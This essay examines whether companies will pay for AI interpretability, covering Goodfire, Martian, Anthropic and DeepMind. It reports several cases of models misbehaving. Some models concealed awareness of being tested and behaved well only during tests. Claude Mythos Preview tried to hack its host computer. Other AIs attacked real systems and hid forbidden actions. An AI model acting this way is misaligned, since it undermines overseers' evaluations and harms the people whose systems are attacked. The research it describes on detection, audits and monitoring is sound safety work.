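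Rakuten's privacy rules kept Goodfire from training the probes on real customer data, so it used invented examples and hoped the results would carry over. The system had to work in both English and Japanese, and to mark the exact words to remove instead of just flagging a sentence. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features carried over best, which Deng thought was because the training data was noisy. On other tasks with cleaner data, simpler probes on the raw activations often did better. Deng and Bissell gave no error rates, so it's hard to compare the system with an ordinary privacy filter.

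Even so, Rakuten is the clearest example here of a company using interpretability methods in its everyday business. It gets a fast detector, which can be useful even if nobody can explain why the model represents personal information as it does. Customers may therefore be more willing to pay for interpretability tools than for the explanations that Ginsberg and Upadhyay wanted to fund.

Goodfire's staff see customers as important to the research, though mainly as a source of problems. Bissell called Goodfire "an AI research company above all else". Deng said that McGrath, the chief scientist, spends a lot of time talking to customers, then tries the best existing methods on their problems and studies where they fail. Problems with sparse autoencoders, for example, led to work on possible replacements. So one part of the incentive argument is working as the founders hoped, because commercial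 demand is influencing what the researchers study. But with more than 40 employees and $150 million in new investment by February 2026, Goodfire could work on its customers' problems for years without covering its costs from their fees.

Some of Goodfire's partners may not be paying customers. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, to find biological concepts inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It is also collaborating with Mayo Clinic, which it hopes will lead to new diagnostic tools. AI Engineer reports that one result is a free resource with predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants. Such projects could be good advertising or lead to paid work with drug companies, but a free resource brings in no revenue itself.

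The sums raised by smaller companies also came from investors. Tilde, another 2024 startup, raised $8 million and released its own tool for controlling models a week before Ember. Contrary Research reports that Tilde has since shifted towards infrastructure that makes interpretability research cheaper, so its most likely buyers are other people in the field. Wisent, which sells guardrails that read and change a model's activations, had raised at most £500,000 by August 2025.

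OpenAI has also shown interest in Goodfire. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A purchase for more than $5 billion would reward Goodfire's investors handsomely, but it would be more a bet on the company's future value than a payment for work done.

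A smaller arrangement did go ahead. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays for this. If it does, Goodfire has a customer among the large laboratories. Ginsberg and Upadhyay had said in 2024 that those laboratories had no good reason to do interpretability work themselves.

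## Do large laboratories neglect interpretability, and would customers fund what safety needs?

In 2024 the founders told Cerebral Valley that "nobody else is going to do this". Taken literally, that was false, because researchers at large laboratories had been working on interpretability for years. Chris Olah ran one of the first systematic efforts to work out what happens inside neural networks, first at Google and then at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company made this research central to its direction from the start and was applying it to language models by 2021.

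They also made more careful claims in the same interview, which are harder to dismiss. They said nobody else would solve the problem "effectively", and that most of the billions the large companies raise goes to training new models.

### What the laboratories do

Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Amodei thought this was a small fraction of the total, because even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and said Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups.

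Amodei also saw a commercial reason for the research. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. In mortgage lending, for example, the law can require an explanation, which rules out a model that nobody can see inside. He told competitors who didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage to invest more themselves. He was partly trying to goad them, and he was describing a plan rather than actual revenue. But his reasoning contradicts the founders' view that a company selling capable models has little to gain from understanding them, because a model is worth more to a bank if the bank can legally use it.

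Anthropic has since used interpretability to check models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases by other means.

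Some of Anthropic's research has no obvious buyer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons, the small units of a network. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Competitors can read and use this work for free, so the founders' argument would predict that a laboratory would skip it.

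Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team. Its leader, Neel Nanda, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer saw a way to do so in time. Nanda still expected partial understanding to help people test models, monitor them and investigate failures. He did not expect interpretability, or anything else, to prove that a model isn't deceptive.

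The team's work on sparse autoencoders helped to change its direction. To split a model's activity into features, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations, a, as a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then uses that list to rebuild the activations. In a common version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖a − â‖² + μ · Σfᵢ

Here â is the rebuilt version, so the first term measures the error. The second term adds up the entries of f, which cannot be negative, and μ sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will stand for a single concept that they did not have to choose in advance.

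A linear probe starts from a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as harmfulness. The researcher records activations, a, for harmful and harmless prompts, then finds weights, w, that make the weighted sum w · a high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls this "the dumbest possible technique".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, describes how DeepMind's researchers compared ways of detecting harmful prompts. They expected a probe built on a few sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than one built on raw activations, because the features were supposed to be meaningful. This expectation was mostly wrong, and the simple linear probes did better. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, probes detected harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the requests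 got past the model's usual refusals.

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders still work well when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and need ideas, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. The probe that outperformed sparse autoencoders can flag a harmful prompt without explaining how the model recognises harm. As with routing, flagging harmful prompts required less understanding of the model than researchers had expected.

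There is less evidence about OpenAI. Martian's own prize announcement lists it with Anthropic among the companies that have trained sparse autoencoders with millions of features. Amodei credited OpenAI and DeepMind with "some interpretability efforts" and urged them to devote more resources to it. OpenAI has since brought in Goodfire as an outside evaluator, perhaps without paying it.

The founders' claim holds up better if it is limited to work as ambitious as their own aim of turning whole models into readable programs. The laboratories have become less interested in such work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

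Neither team attributes the change to a lack of profit. DeepMind's researchers thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still a long way off and partial methods were already proving useful. Lindsey says Anthropic's team now has more urgent work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Claude and other AIs have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

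### A small share of a large budget

The founders were probably right that laboratories spend most of their money on other things. But a small share of a very large budget can be more than a startup could spend. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. If the company spent a hypothetical 0.1% of that on interpretability, it would be spending $17 million in three months, nearly twice Martian's $9 million seed round.

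The laboratories' publications cited here don't give a budget or total staff count for interpretability, but some indicate the scale of the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues number 20, all at Anthropic, while Martian had ten employees or fewer in 2024. According to Wiblin, DeepMind's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as it took to train GPT-3 for its sparse autoencoders on one family of models, Gemma 2. But a DeepMind subteam devoted to using these methods in commercial models planned to start with only two people.

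Anthropic's *Research* page lists 232 posts across seven teams. Of these, 35 (about 15%) are on interpretability and 50 are on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. These counts are a rough measure of output, since a short blog post counts the same as a year-long project and the list leaves out most of the work of building new models. They can't show whether the founders' claim about where the money goes is true.

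Anthropic spends more on interpretability than Martian does, but it may still not be spending enough to keep up with its own products. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and worried that interpretability was losing. Yet the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda told Wiblin that it was probably too popular relative to other work on alignment. He thought the romance of understanding alien minds attracted people, as did good teaching materials and the small amount of computing power a beginner needs.

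### Where customers and safety want the same thing

The founders expected the same research to serve both customers and safety. In monitoring, for example, a company that runs a chatbot wants to catch harmful requests cheaply, and so does anyone worried about misuse. According to Wiblin's summary, having a second language model check each request costs perhaps 100 times as much as using a probe. Many companies would check only some of their traffic at that price, but they can afford to check all of it with a probe.

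Debugging and audits can also serve both purposes. In a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide it instead. A regulator would want to know this, as would a company that had paid for a model without that knowledge. But classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons at the everyday task of detecting harmful text.

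Some supporters of safety startups accept that markets price safety badly, because a company can cut corners and leave other people to bear the harm. They still think companies can spread safety tools faster than research groups can. A manager who would never read a paper on monitoring can buy a monitor, and researchers learn from sales whether anyone wants what they have made. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, which by one estimate has saved a million lives. The supporters also compare AI with card payments, where other companies besides banks can stop fraud. A request to a model may pass through several companies' software, including a router, and each company could add a check. This argument is about safety companies in general, not about Martian, and some of the people making it have a stake in such companies. But it implies that a router company can improve safety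 even if its router does not depend on interpretability.

They add that governments can require a safety measure more easily once companies can buy it. In 2025, Amodei opposed a legal requirement to examine the inside of models because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. A working product could help lawmakers decide, and the law would then bring the product customers.

### Where they part

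Suppose a company's coding assistant mishandles time zones 200 times a month, and each mistake takes up half an hour of an engineer's time, at $80 an hour. The mistakes cost the company $8,000 a month. A tool that prevents three-quarters of them would save it $6,000 a month, and the company can confirm this by counting the mistakes that remain.

Suppose someone sells a test for hidden deception. One model in 1,000 is dangerously deceptive, and the test catches half of those models and never raises a false alarm. It will find nothing in 1,999 out of every 2,000 models. A clean result lowers the risk that a model is dangerous from 0.1% to 0.05%, a change no customer can observe. If a dangerous model would do $50 million of damage, and catching it prevents all of that, the test is worth an average of $25,000 per model. But if only a tenth of the damage would fall on the customer, the test is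 worth just $2,500 to the customer, and the rest of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying for it.

Such a test can also make the seller's own product look worse. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a difference in activations to steer the model away from the idea that it was in a test. A company interested only in sales would have had good reason to stop at 0%, so Anthropic's decision to keep going is some evidence that laboratories fund this work for reasons other than immediate revenue.

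A seller could show that a test works by planting problems for it to find. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw and others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some making good use of interpretability tools. Martian called for benchmarks of this kind in its prize announcement, such as giving a model a secret and checking whether a method can recover it. Customers could then compare tests by how many planted problems each one finds, even if the tests never find a problem in their own models. However, natural flaws may look nothing like planted ones.

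Large laboratories may be better customers for these tests than the businesses that use their models. A laboratory bears more of the consequences when its model attacks someone, and it must explain the incident to the public. It also has access to the model's internals. But if laboratories are the main buyers, a company selling the tests depends on the organisations that the founders thought had no reason to care.

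### The rocketry comparison

Some AI safety researchers worry that laboratories have too much reason to fund interpretability. They compare it with the space race, which at its peak took 4.4% of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so scientists who thought they were exploring space may have been helping to build missiles. Similarly, researchers who study a model's internals for safety reasons may show a laboratory where the model is inefficient and how to make it more powerful. They make this argument about the whole field and don't discuss Martian.

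However, less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and NASA often adapted existing military rockets instead of developing technology for the military to use. Other researchers have also offered a simpler explanation, that interpretability is popular because its projects have clear boundaries and give quick feedback, which is rare in alignment research, and because the skills are useful in ordinary machine-learning jobs. One of these researchers knew of no major advance in AI capabilities that had depended on interpretability.

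Another researcher in that debate doubted that mechanistic interpretability gets much more funding because companies see it as a direct commercial bet. The researcher guessed, from personal experience rather than published budgets, that a direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for safety staff at AI companies who are meant to work on catastrophic risks. Companies might have other reasons to fund this work, such as attracting talented staff and looking responsible to regulators.

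The incentive argument has a problem whether or not interpretability helps laboratories build stronger models. If it does, laboratories already have the commercial motive the founders said they lacked, and the research may speed up the dangers it is supposed to reduce. If it doesn't, the companies with the best access to models have found little commercial use for it, and a router company needs a reason to expect better. The founders' position is strongest if understanding models is more useful for choosing among finished ones than for building new ones. That could be true, since a router company mainly needs to know where models differ, but Martian has not published the evidence.

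### Who pays for the deeper research?

Martian's prize announcement turned the sceptic's criticisms into four problems for entrants: making explanations general, useful and complete, and making the methods work on the largest models. Researchers have traced how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, works out who receives something in sentences that follow a set template, but the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover pronouns in realistic text. Reasoning models add another difficulty because they work through a problem over many steps, and explaining how a model produces each step may not explain how it arrives at the answer.

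Martian acknowledged that a sceptic could call the field "useless". DeepMind's sparse autoencoders did fail to beat simple methods at detecting harmful prompts, and Martian requires entrants to make this kind of comparison.

Yet Martian also said that the field was "severely underinvested" in mathematical foundations. It wanted a formal account of what makes an explanation correct and of when two explanations are the same. It was itself exploring several branches of mathematics, including the geometry of how models represent information. None of this work is likely to produce a tool that beats a linear probe soon. The two demands are compatible if only finished tools have to beat simple methods and the mathematics is an investment in later tools, but then somebody has to fund the mathematics until those tools exist.

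Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had the same disagreement. One commenter objected to choosing research by its expected impact within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed them if they had thought this way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team chose the practical approach even though it has no router to sell and says its priority is making advanced AI go well, so things other than customer pressure can also pull researchers away from deep theory.

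Shallow methods can also fail in ways that matter for safety. When an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to hack the computer it was running on, Anthropic's researchers found that its features for security risks and unsafe code were active. According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking these features made the model more aggressive, because it had been using them to recognise that an action was too risky. A probe could have detected the features, but anyone selling their removal as a safety product would first have needed to know what they did, or at least to test the effect of blocking them.

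A customer with a recurring coding error might pay for that kind of knowledge if simpler fixes had failed. A customer seems much less likely to pay for a general theory of explanation. Martian listed such a theory among the work its $1 million could support and did not require the winners to produce anything it could sell, so it was offering to fund the theory as a donor would.
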